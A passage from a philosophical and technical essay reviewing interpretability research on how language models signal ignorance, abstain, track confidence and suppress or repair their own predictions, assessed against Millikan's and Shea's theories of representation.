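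Probably no single signal covers all the ways a model can be unable to answer. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) searched Gemma 2 for features that detect whether a passage answers a question. The best features were about 80% accurate on the dataset used to find them. Some also worked well on equations with an undefined variable, but they did badly on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The model had different features that worked well for those questions and for recognising celebrities. It would therefore be hard to attribute a content as general as *I can't answer this* to any of these features.

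### Refusals with different reasons

Models also decline harmful requests, though they often contain the information needed to answer them. If the same direction is active in both cases, it can't represent only ignorance.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four prompts. Each set contains a question about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, a similar request that the model should refuse on grounds such as safety or privacy, and a slightly altered version of each that it should answer. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the average activation for the answerable version from the average for the refused one to get a direction. In the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, where 1 would mean identical directions.

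A probe trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals 80–86% of the time, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals only 58–63% of the time, not far above chance. The features that distinguish the two kinds of refusal appear mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues therefore describe the model as first committing to refuse and then specifying the grounds.

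If this is right, some late features that look like representations of ignorance may only help the model explain a refusal it is already going to give. They would affect whether it writes "I don't have information about that" or "I can't help with that", but not whether it declines. The shared direction would not have become active unless something earlier had responded to the fictional name or the sensitive request, and that earlier signal could well be about the name.

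Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added ambiguous questions to the comparison. The two prompts in each pair differ in as few words as possible. For instance, "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" becomes a question about an invented novel, and a question about the 2006 film *Casino Royale* becomes ambiguous when the year is removed. They calculated directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm from 64 pairs of each kind, and steered the model Qwen3-4B along them.

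Steering along the ambiguity direction changed how often the model abstained on ambiguous questions and questions about unknown things, but not on harmful requests. Steering along either of the other two directions affected all three kinds. In one example, the researchers asked who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in a real film. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it didn't recall the character. When the researchers subtracted the harm direction, the model wrote that Susie Trenton was a main character and invented an actress for the part.

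The directions Itai and colleagues found overlap much less than those of Son and colleagues. The cosine was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Two random directions in this model would typically give about 0.02. Part of the difference may come from how the layers were chosen. Son and colleagues reported the layer where their directions were most alike, while Itai and colleagues compared the directions that worked best for steering, which came from different layers. The models and prompts also differed, so it isn't clear how large the shared part usually is.

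The distinction between *an answer would be false* and *an answer would be marked wrong* seemed unimportant earlier, but it matters for the shared direction. Instructions for picking a lock can be accurate, and training may still penalise a model for giving them. If training preserved a single mechanism because it prevented both false answers and harmful ones, falsehood explains only some of its successes, whereas the fact that *a substantive answer would be penalised* explains all of them. On Millikan's theory, this would be the shared direction's descriptive content, alongside the command to withhold the answer. That content is still about the model's reply, but not about whether anything the model represents is true.

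If any part of the missing-knowledge direction represents ignorance, it would have to be the part that other kinds of refusal don't share. Neither experiment shows what that part represents. Both groups created missing knowledge by asking about invented things, so the questions differ in more than whether the model can answer them. The direction could represent that the model has stored nothing, or only that the name is unfamiliar. Itai and colleagues say the meaning of their directions remains unresolved.

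### The first word of a refusal

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, traced refusals up to the last step before the model writes them and compared them with confabulations, which are confident wrong answers whose errors the model doesn't detect. The test has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. They cover well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and events after the training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, declined 147 and confabulated on 402.

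All 147 refusals were for questions about later events, nearly all of which mention a year. The model got about two thirds of the 153 obscure questions wrong and declined none of them. So the producer seems to need a cue that the question is about something recent, and not just ignorance of the answer. On a producer-based theory, the resulting signal might represent only *this is about a recent event*. Millikan could still say that it represents a likely error, since the model answered only 95 of the 488 questions about later events correctly. A date would then play the role that a rare name played in the earlier example.

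The date can't be the whole explanation, because the model also confabulated on 246 questions about later events. Among these and the refusals, a probe on the model's activations was 9.6 percentage points better at predicting whether the model would confabulate or refuse than the best prediction from the question's text. Kazei points out that this is unsurprising, because the model has to either decline or answer, so the activations just before its first word must reflect which it will do. But whether an answer is true depends on the world, and the model doesn't have to represent it. The probes predicted correctness only slightly better than the question's text and category did.

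Kazei then used a dictionary of 32,768 features to break down the direction that separates refusals from confabulations. Several features active during refusals are associated with apologies, polite phrases or official language. One of them, number 2191, promotes the word "as", and the model's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei added this feature's direction to the activations for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. When the addition was strong enough, the most likely first token became a refusal opener for all 30. Adding the apology feature's direction never produced an apology.

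But only about a third of the replies that began this way ended as refusals. In the others, the model wrote something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Kazei got the same proportion of refusals by forcing the reply to start with the opener without changing the activations. The feature therefore seems to affect refusal only by changing the first word.

This is weaker than *withhold the answer*. The feature's immediate consumer is the step that turns activations into probabilities for the next word, which does its job when "As" is a suitable opening, whatever comes next. In ordinary text, the feature is presumably useful wherever the next word is "as". It resembles the features that promote "no" in the experiments on injected thoughts, and is closer than any other signal here to Ramsey's firing pin. If anything in this model represents its ignorance, we should look for it among the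 causes of feature 2191.

Pushing the activations the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left nearly all the correct answers intact. Suppressing a refusal rarely produced a correct answer, so these abstentions were mostly useful. On a consumer theory, their usefulness matters more than how crude the cue was.

Kazei also looked for a feature that marks confabulations and found only features for particular topics, phrasings and ways of starting an answer. If the model represented *the answer being formed is probably false*, we might expect some feature to be active across its false answers. The search could have missed such a feature, though, because the dictionary came from the base model and captured only about half of the variation in these activations. Also, if a model has a signal that prevents false answers, the false answers it still gives are disproportionately ones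 where that signal was weak, so it would be better to look at questions where the model began to retrieve a false answer and then declined.

Qwen3-1.7B also has the opposite default from the one Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Qwen tries to answer unless something marks the question as one to decline, whereas Haiku declines unless something suppresses the refusal. Llama 3.2 3B seems more like Haiku, as it declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it didn't answer correctly. Kazei suggests that the default depends on how developers train a model after pretraining. If so, "I don't know" may depend in one model on a signal that the answer would be wrong, and in another on the absence of a signal that it would be right.

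### Keeping the question and changing the knowledge

Nearly all of these experiments compare different questions, so the name, date or topic changes along with the model's knowledge. A cleaner test would keep the question the same and change what the model has learned. For example, researchers could take a minor player whom the model doesn't know and train copies of the model on different sentences.

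| Added training | Player is obscure | Name is unfamiliar to the model | Nothing retrieved | An answer would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | true | true | true | true |
| Sentences that mention the player but not the birthplace | true | false | true | true |
| As many sentences, including the correct birthplace | true | false | false | false |

If the abstention direction weakened equally in both trained copies, it would be tracking the name's familiarity. If it weakened only in the copy that had learned the birthplace, it would be tracking something about the fact. The last two columns are harder to separate. Researchers could teach a copy a false birthplace, but unless the model had other evidence about the player, nothing inside it would indicate that the city was wrong. So even a signal whose function is to detect errors would probably stay inactive.

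Several studies come close, but no published experiment seems to have done this while measuring an abstention direction. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that research on editing a model's knowledge usually checks whether its answers change, not whether its judgement of what it can answer changes too.

Brzezinka compared two models with versions that had received further training on Polish text, using the same names and questions. The correlation between the probe's familiarity score and a subject's popularity rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one pair and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. This is good evidence that the familiarity signal depends on what the model has read and isn't fixed by the wording of the question. But the Polish text would have contained both names and facts, so the comparison can't separate the second row of the table from the third. Brzezinka also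 trained a new probe for each version, and these models didn't decline questions, so there was no abstention for the signal to control.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes training a model to report whether it knew the answer to a question, then testing it on facts about invented events that it had only recently learned. The statistic *d′* measured how well its reports separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't, with zero for guessing. The model scored 0.65, which would correspond to being right about 63% of the time if the two kinds of question were equally common and the model had no bias towards "yes" or "no". The study concludes that the model uses its internal states instead of relying on familiar words. But familiarity is hard to rule out, because an invented name that appears more often in the new material may be both more familiar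 and easier to learn facts about.

*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) tested a confidence estimator, trained on one version of a model, after further training had changed what the model knew. The estimator partly followed the change, but not consistently across models. An abstention direction might also lag, remaining strong for facts the model had just learned. That would suggest it responds to something other than the current state of the model's memory. But this result wouldn't refute Millikan's account, on which a signal can represent a likely error even if its producer detects only an imperfect cue.

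Editing individual facts would be faster than further training, but it may not give the model knowledge in the normal way. ROME and MEMIT change a stored fact by altering selected weights. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), they add an amplified signal that captures the attention of later layers and suppresses the old fact without erasing it. This is a particular problem here because the unknown-name direction also affects how much later heads attend to the name, so an edit could change those heads' behaviour regardless of what the direction represents.

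Repeated edits have wider effects. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B and measured how strongly it preferred its own remembered answers to answers in a passage. With the gentlest editing method, the model's score on a general knowledge test didn't change, but the strength of this preference varied 36% less across unedited facts. Such a model may be worse at judging what it knows, even if it knows just as much. Researchers would do better to make a few edits at a time and check that the abstention direction hasn't changed for other players.

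Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, would test the same idea in reverse. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) treats refusal as a sign that a fact has gone, on the assumption that a well-trained model declines when it doesn't know, which is the connection we want to test. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) instead identify the pattern of activity inside the model that goes with a particular person or thing, and train the model to suppress it. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the success rate of attempts to recover the removed subject from 64% to 20%.

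Researchers could measure the unknown-name direction before and after making a model unlearn the facts about a famous player. The player would still be famous, so if the direction became active for the player's name after unlearning, it would not be tracking obscurity. But unlearning would also remove the name's familiarity, so the test could not show whether the direction tracks familiarity or knowledge of the facts.

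## Which confidence signal drives the decision to abstain

If a model abstains *because* its confidence is low, a later part of the network is using a signal about the model's own answers, which makes that part a candidate consumer of the signal. Psychologists divide metacognition into monitoring, or judging how one's thinking is going, and control, or acting on that judgement. According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), researchers have not agreed on what "metacognition" means for language models. Separating monitoring from control is still useful, because a signal could correlate with a model's errors without controlling anything.

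### Confidence before the model could abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested control in four phases. They took 1,000 factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and gave each four possible answers.

In the first phase, the models had to choose an answer, and the researchers measured their confidence in two ways. Calibrated confidence is the probability the model assigns to its chosen option, corrected for overconfidence. The correction divides the model's scores by a constant, which the researchers chose using another 1,000 questions so that, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. For verbal confidence, the researchers showed the model its own answer in a new prompt and asked it to pick one of ten labels, from "No chance" to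 "Almost certain".

The second phase used the same questions but added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. The last two columns of this table give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random would give 50%.

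| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained when it could | Calibrated confidence | Verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 75% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 63% | 53% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 68% | 56% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 70% | 60% |

Kumaran and colleagues then used confidence from the first phase to predict abstention in the second:

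P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁*C* + β₂*D*)),

where *C* is calibrated confidence and *D* is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right, with the options in a different order each time. For Gemma, the fitted values of β₀, β₁ and β₂ were 2.69, −5.57 and −0.84. On a question of average difficulty (*D* = 0.66), Gemma would abstain half the time if its confidence was 38%, and 23% of the time if its confidence was 60%.

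On a first-order reading, the models abstain because of something about the question. The researchers tested this by controlling for the difficulty score, a retrieval score for how closely Wikipedia extracts match the question, and ten numbers that summarise the question's topic and wording. With all the measures on the same scale, confidence had about ten times as large an effect on whether GPT-4o abstained as any of these controls.

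The controls are imperfect. The ten numbers capture only 23% of the variation between questions, and 320 questions got a retrieval score of zero because the search found nothing on Wikipedia for them. Confidence also does not explain most of GPT-4o's abstentions. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect prediction, confidence alone scored 0.11, and confidence with all the controls scored 0.14.

Gemma's activations give a better reason to doubt the first-order reading. They predicted both kinds of confidence just before the answer, but neither kind at the end of the question, before the model had read the options. A signal that depended only on an unfamiliar name in the question should already have been present at the end of the question. So this confidence probably isn't the same signal as the unknown-name direction.

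### Steering confidence and setting the threshold

The third phase tested whether confidence causes abstention. For this, Kumaran and colleagues needed a direction in Gemma's activations. On questions where the model could abstain, they calculated a margin:

*m* = (confidence in the best answer) − (confidence in abstaining).

From the questions Gemma had answered correctly, the researchers selected 25 with a large margin and 25 with a small one. They subtracted the average activation for the small-margin questions from the average for the large-margin ones, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

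Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions without steering. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The added vector was at most 6% as long as the residual stream vector, whereas Ferrando and colleagues added one about twice as long as the residual stream vector. The smaller addition makes it more likely that the direction also affects abstention at the strength it has without steering.

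Steering could have changed the model's confidence or the policy that turns confidence into a decision. Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to separate these two paths. It estimates how much steering changes an intermediate quantity and how much that quantity changes abstention, then multiplies the two. The path through confidence had an effect of −0.55, which is 67% of the total effect of −0.82. The path through policy had an effect of −0.22, or 26%. A further effect of −0.32 went through neither. The three add up to more than the total because the scale isn't additive, so the percentages aren't shares of a whole.

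In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. Confidence from the first phase and the instructed threshold affected GPT-4o's decisions about equally. When its confidence was 80%, the model should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

These experiments are the strongest evidence so far that a language model contains a consumer of confidence. The researchers measured confidence before the model could abstain, so the measurement couldn't simply reflect a decision to abstain. Small changes along one direction then made abstention more or less frequent. The fourth phase also suggests that confidence isn't just a command to abstain, because the same level of confidence led to an answer under one instruction and to an abstention under another.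 Millikan's theory requires a purely descriptive signal to combine with a goal in this way. This dependence on instructions also makes confidence less like Ramsey's firing pin, which always has the same effect.

This flexibility has limits. The instruction that worked for GPT-4o barely worked for Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to try 20 rewordings to find a suitable one. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the prompt gives the penalty for a wrong answer instead of a threshold. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *w* and abstaining earns 0, a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above *w*/(1 + *w*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they abstained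 about as often whatever the penalty. They may be able to compare their confidence with a threshold only when the prompt states it.

### Low confidence or readiness to abstain

The steering vector comes from a margin that includes the model's confidence in abstaining. Average confidence was 0.64 in the best answer and 0.12 in abstaining for the large-margin group, and 0.29 and 0.27 for the small-margin group. The vector could therefore encode how well the evidence supports an answer, how ready the model is to abstain, or both. If it encodes only readiness to abstain, its content is closer to *withhold the answer* than to anything about the answer's truth.

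The mediation analysis can't settle this, because it measures the path through confidence by the change in the same margin. Gemma chooses whichever option has the highest probability, so it abstains exactly when the margin is negative. Suppose a vector only made the model more likely to output "5", the number of the abstention option. That would reduce the margin and, since the five probabilities add up to 1, the probability of the best answer. The analysis would then attribute much of the effect to confidence, even though the vector carried no information about the evidence for any answer.

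The steering results also fit readiness to abstain fairly well. At one extreme of steering, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and was right on 59.2% of those. At the other, it answered 93% and was right on 53.7%. If its answers to the first group didn't change, it was right on about half of the additional questions. The vector changed how often Gemma answered much more than it separated right answers from wrong ones.

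Even without steering, abstaining often didn't help the models. If a wrong answer loses a point, GPT-4o would score 27.4 per 100 questions by answering all of them, but it scored only 16.6 when it could abstain. Abstaining would have raised its score only if a wrong answer lost more than about 1.5 points. The content of low confidence could still be *an answer given now would be wrong*. The vervet monkeys' eagle calls can represent eagles though most are false alarms, and the prompt told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry". But the content can't rest on how well abstention worked in this experiment, so we would need to know what training rewarded.

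We also don't know which part of the network is the consumer. Kumaran and colleagues' two stages, confidence and policy, describe what the model computes, and they make no claims about which circuits carry it out. Their probes also show that confidence only partly explains abstention. Even after controlling for both measures of confidence, they could use Gemma's activations just before its answer to distinguish, 77% of the time, questions on which it would later abstain from those it would answer. They recorded these activations when abstaining wasn't an option, and they don't know what the extra information is. It isn't hidden knowledge of the right answer, because adding a probe for correctness didn't improve the prediction of abstention.

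### Confidence that follows commitment

Verbal confidence was worse than calibrated confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in all four models, yet it helped predict abstention even after controlling for calibrated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examines why. A model answered a question and reported its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and confidence scale, verbal confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 16 percentage points. Calibrated confidence predicted the two about equally well.

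A threshold alone could produce such a gap. If verbal confidence were a rough estimate of whether the answer is right, and the model abstained whenever the estimate was too low, the estimate would predict abstention perfectly but correctness only roughly. To test this, Kumaran removed from verbal confidence everything that calibrated confidence could predict. In the median case, the remainder still distinguished answers the model would give from those it would withhold 64% of the time. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing. If the remainder had been further evidence about the answer, it should have predicted correctness better than chance.

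Kumaran also recorded Gemma 4 31B's activations just after its answer, before the prompt mentioned abstaining. Probes on these activations scored 94% at predicting whether the model would later abstain and 66% at predicting whether its answer was correct, and the two probe directions were almost at right angles. Steering along a direction specific to verbal confidence changed how often the model abstained. Since that direction came from activations recorded before the model could abstain, it can't reflect the probability of an abstention option in the prompt. It can still reflect the model's readiness to stand by its answer, which is how Kumaran interprets verbal confidence.

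The content of this signal may therefore be mostly directive, something like *stand by this answer*. On Shea's theory, it could also describe the answer as right only if answers were more likely to be right when the signal was present. Millikan's theory doesn't require a correlation now, but a signal that never accompanied right answers could hardly have survived because it let them through. On both theories, then, we need to look at questions like those in training, where the part of verbal confidence that seems unrelated to correctness may have been more informative. Or training may have rewarded models for sounding consistent, whether or not they were right, in which case this part would not describe the answer as right.

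### Training models to predict their own accuracy

In the experiments so far, researchers had to guess what training rewarded. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) avoided this by doing the training themselves. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. They added a small set of trainable weights to each model, and a probe at the end of the network to turn its activations into the prediction. They tested the models on different topics from those in training.

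Before training, the percentages the models gave as their chance of being right had a correlation of 0.04 with their actual accuracy. After training, the correlation between the probe's predictions and accuracy was 0.73. The improvement occurred for every model on every set of questions, though part of it may come from reading a probe instead of asking for a percentage.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the predictions were tracking. One possibility is accuracy. Another is how concentrated the model's answers are, which they define as

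1 − *H* / log *M*,

where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. This is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The concentration is 0.88, whichever option is right. But accuracy is 0.97 if the model favours the right option and 0.01 if it favours a wrong one.

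On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84). The other models mostly showed the same pattern. The difference seems to depend on how similar the test questions are to the training questions. The arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplications, and the models had trained on harder multiplications and on easy additions and subtractions. On questions about science or medicine, the predictions of models trained on arithmetic followed concentration instead.

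Yax and colleagues compare the tracking of concentration to a first-person judgement, because the model uses information about its own state and can do so on any topic. They compare the tracking of accuracy to a third-person judgement, like that of an observer who has learned which subjects someone is good at. This is a problem for treating accurate confidence as the sign of self-monitoring, because the predictions that best matched the model's success may have depended least on how it was processing the question.

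Another possibility is that training on more than 100,000 sums made the modified network good enough at arithmetic to detect the original model's mistakes. A correlation of 0.99 requires it to predict low accuracy for particular multiplications on which the original model is confidently wrong. If it did detect those mistakes, its predictions would be more like an assessment of another model's answers than an expression of its own uncertainty. The two networks were not quite the same, because the added weights left the modified one unable to answer the questions at all.

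### What the prediction represents

On an informational theory, the content of the prediction probably changes with the topic. Usher's conditions are not the same as correlation, but the results suggest that the conditions would select *I am likely to be right* for the arithmetic questions and *my answers are concentrated* for the medical ones. If the model confidently predicts success on a medical question and keeps giving the same wrong answer, we would normally call it overconfident, but on this view its prediction would be correct because its answers are concentrated.

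A theory based on function can treat it as an error. Training adjusted the added weights because doing so brought the prediction closer to the model's accuracy. The prediction therefore has the function of matching accuracy, and its content can be *likely to be right* on every topic. Concentration is just the evidence behind the prediction when the topic is unfamiliar, and it is misleading when the model has learned something false. The case resembles the rarity detector, but its history is much clearer because the researchers chose the target and recorded the training.

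The two contents may also belong to different states. Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe in the middle of the network. In science and medicine, the predictions still followed concentration, but in arithmetic they no longer followed accuracy much better than they followed concentration. Perhaps an earlier state tracks concentration, and later layers combine it with other evidence to predict accuracy. On Shea's theory, the earlier state could then represent concentration, just as earlier states represent colour and local motion in the example of a moving object, and only the final prediction would represent the chance of being right. A state that represents concentration would be about the model, but not about whether any of the model's representations are true.

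The training algorithm and then the researchers use the probe's prediction, but no mechanism in the model consumes it. The prediction could have content in the way a thermometer reading does, through the purposes of the people who make and read the instrument, but this wouldn't show that the unmodified model represented its own accuracy. Training the probe shows only that information about accuracy was available, or that the added weights could learn to compute it. For the model itself to represent its chance of being right, some part of it would have to use the signal, for instance to decide whether to answer.

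### Signals that predict errors but go unused

Several studies have found signals of a model's errors that don't seem to affect what it says. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on activations recorded while models solved mathematics problems step by step. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe gave a wrong solution a higher error score than a right one 95% of the time. Yet the model hardly ever hedged, and when asked to rate its confidence out of 5, it averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

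Yuan and colleagues tried to use the signal to improve the model's reasoning, and all four methods failed. Subtracting the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Replacing activations from a wrong solution with activations from a right one lowered accuracy or left it unchanged, and one blend of the two reduced it to zero. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic rather than causal.

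These failures are weaker evidence than they look. A signal that a solution is wrong needn't contain the right solution, so changing the signal may not correct the error. A model could still use the signal to hedge or abstain, even if nobody could use it to repair the reasoning. The high confidence ratings and the lack of hedging are more relevant, because a consumer of the signal should affect both.

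The signal may also partly reflect how hard the problem is instead of whether the solution is right. When the researchers generated 12 solutions to each problem with Qwen2.5-3B and used the probe to pick the best, the chosen solution was right 62% of the time. Choosing at random gave 56%, and taking the most common answer gave 75%. A probe that could tell good solutions from bad ones should have done much better, since at least one of the 12 was right for 88% of the problems. The probe may mostly have distinguished hard problems from easy ones. It did give wrong solutions somewhat higher error scores than right ones to the same problem, but only a few dozen problems allowed the comparison.

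In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected errors such as a wrong unit or an off-by-one number, including types of error missing from its training. This makes it more likely that the activations carry general information about errors. The study leaves open whether the model uses that information when it writes. Information about the answer itself can go unused. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to report one of about 50 values. When it reported the wrong one, a probe on its final layer recovered the right value 74% of the time.

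Whether a signal has a causal role can also depend on its position. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found that activations at several points after an answer predict whether the model will later judge that answer to be wrong. Interventions showed that the first of these points helps to cause the judgement but some of the later ones don't, a difference that a probe alone would not have clearly revealed.

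Informational and consumer theories differ on whether these signals represent the model's errors, just as they differ on the unused information in abstention circuits. Even on a consumer theory, such a signal may have some other content if the model uses it in a way nobody has tested. Yuan and colleagues suggest that training could teach models to act on their error signals. If it did, a probe might give the same results before and after. But a consumer theorist would say that the signal came to represent the model's errors only through the training, which therefore did more than make an existing representation useful.

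## Blocking an answer versus correcting it inside the network

A model that acted on its error signals could correct the false state or just keep it out of the reply. A reward prediction error, for example, changes the expectation it is about. If a model retrieves Chicago as the birthplace of a player born in Denver and then writes "I don't know", it has kept the false state out of its reply but may not have changed it.

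### Withholding, weakening and replacing an answer

A model scores each possible next token and converts these scores, called logits, to probabilities. Each extra point multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with logits of 3 for "Chicago", 2 for "Denver" and 1 for the start of "I don't know".

| Change to the logits | Chicago | Denver | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
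| None | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Blocking: add 4 to "I don't know" | 11% | 4% | 84% |
| Lowering confidence: halve all three | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| Correcting: subtract 2 from "Chicago" | 21% | 58% | 21% |

Blocking and lowering confidence both leave Chicago ahead of Denver. Only correction changes which city the model favours.

Perhaps only correction can show that a signal is about a representation. Shea's argument against a first-order reading of the dopamine signal relied on the expectation becoming more accurate. That argument doesn't apply to blocking, because abstention can succeed without the retrieved city becoming more accurate. A mechanism that blocks answers whenever a name is rare can succeed without any connection to the state that represents Chicago.

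However, neither Millikan's theory nor Shea's test requires a signal to change the state it is about. Both depend on what must be true for the signal's use to succeed. Withholding "Chicago", for example, prevents a wrong answer only if the player wasn't born there. An inspector who throws out cracked plates detects cracks as well as one who repairs the plates. Shea's example of a feeling that one's reasoning is reliable works mostly in this way, since it affects how much people trust a conclusion without supplying a better one.

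Blocking an answer therefore seems to be enough for content, but it is weaker evidence of content than correcting one. An inspector could also throw out every plate from one supplier without looking at any of them, because most of that supplier's plates are cracked. Someone who repairs plates can't take this shortcut, because the repair depends on where the crack is. So components that change particular predictions are a better place to look than abstention for a signal about what an earlier state represents.

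### A head that suppresses copying

A transformer's later layers can't change what an earlier layer computed, but they can add a vector that cancels it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found an attention head in GPT-2 Small that does this. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the prompt. The head, L10H7, attends to that earlier "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

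For 96% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, predicting the token makes the head attend to it more than to any other. For 85%, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. When the researchers removed everything else the head does, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output probabilities. Measured by the size of the change in loss on each token, it kept only 45% of its effect.

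L10H7 responds to what earlier layers predict, not to repetition in the prompt. In one kind of test sentence, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply that person's name. Earlier heads correctly predict "Mary", and L10H7 lowers the logit of "Mary", even though "John" is the name that occurs twice. The suppression is too weak to change the model's answer.

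The candidate metarepresentation is the head's output, the vector that opposes "love". Its consumer is the final step that turns the residual stream into probabilities, where the vector mainly changes the probability of that one word. Suppose the earlier layers give "love" a probability of 50% and the head halves its odds, which lowers the probability to 33%. The loss then falls by 0.42 bits if another word comes next and rises by 0.58 bits if "love" does. The suppression therefore succeeds in lowering the average loss only if "love" comes next less than about 42% of the time.

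So the head's success requires the earlier layers to have been overconfident, but the word they predicted can still sometimes be right. Their prediction is like the monkey's expectation of juice, which can be too high on average even if a particular press brings more than expected. McDougall and colleagues found that the head did harm on almost as many tokens as it helped, though it lowered the loss overall. Removing its direct effect on the output changed the model from overconfident to underconfident.

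The vector is better read as representing *the earlier layers gave this word too high a probability* than the first-order content *this word is unlikely to come next*, because only the former explains the head's success. Suppose the earlier layers give "love" a probability of 10% and it comes next 30% of the time. The word is unlikely, but lowering its probability further would make the predictions worse. The content about the earlier layers also passes Shea's test, because its correctness condition includes what an earlier state represents.

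However, the head responds to a predicted word that is already in the prompt whether or not the prediction is too strong, so it doesn't detect overconfidence. Similarly, the rarity detector responds to a rare name whether or not the model can produce the answer. The head may also read more than the prediction. When the researchers let its attention depend only on the directions that stand for predicted words, the head kept 25% of its effect, or 61% after they adjusted for similar words and for each word's general tendency to attract attention.

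### How suppression develops

The argument also assumes that training preserved the head because it reduced overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues considered this explanation and two others. The head might have formed to cancel crude copying by earlier heads, or it might cancel a side effect of GPT-2's design. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode words and to predict them, which makes it tend to predict the current word again. This last explanation can't fully account for the head, because they also found suppression, though weaker, in models that use separate matrices. They proposed testing the other two by examining models partway through training.

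In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested saved versions of the Pythia models on the sentences about Mary and John. Early in training, the models came to prefer the repeated name, so the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly only 32% of the time. One group of heads was copying the repeated name. At that point, the head that later suppressed this name gave it less than 1% of its attention, but a thousand training steps later it gave it 85%. Putting the fully trained head into the early models closed between 35% and 68% of the gap between their early and final preference for the right name.

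We would expect this order if suppression formed to cancel copying. But the repeated name is always wrong in these sentences, so the head could succeed by representing *this name has already occurred twice*. The order also does not show that copying caused suppression to develop. Dahiya and Blondin suggest testing this by changing the training data or intervening during training.

### Apparent repairs

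Researchers often remove a component to find out what it does. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single attention heads with outputs from unrelated text. Later components often partly compensated for the missing head. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has supplied the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

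Two of the mechanisms behind this apparent correction don't require the network to detect a fault. One is normalisation, in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before calculating the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. By a rough estimate, this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. The consumer is the step that calculates the logits, but the enlargement raises whichever tokens the other components promote, whether or not any prediction is false.

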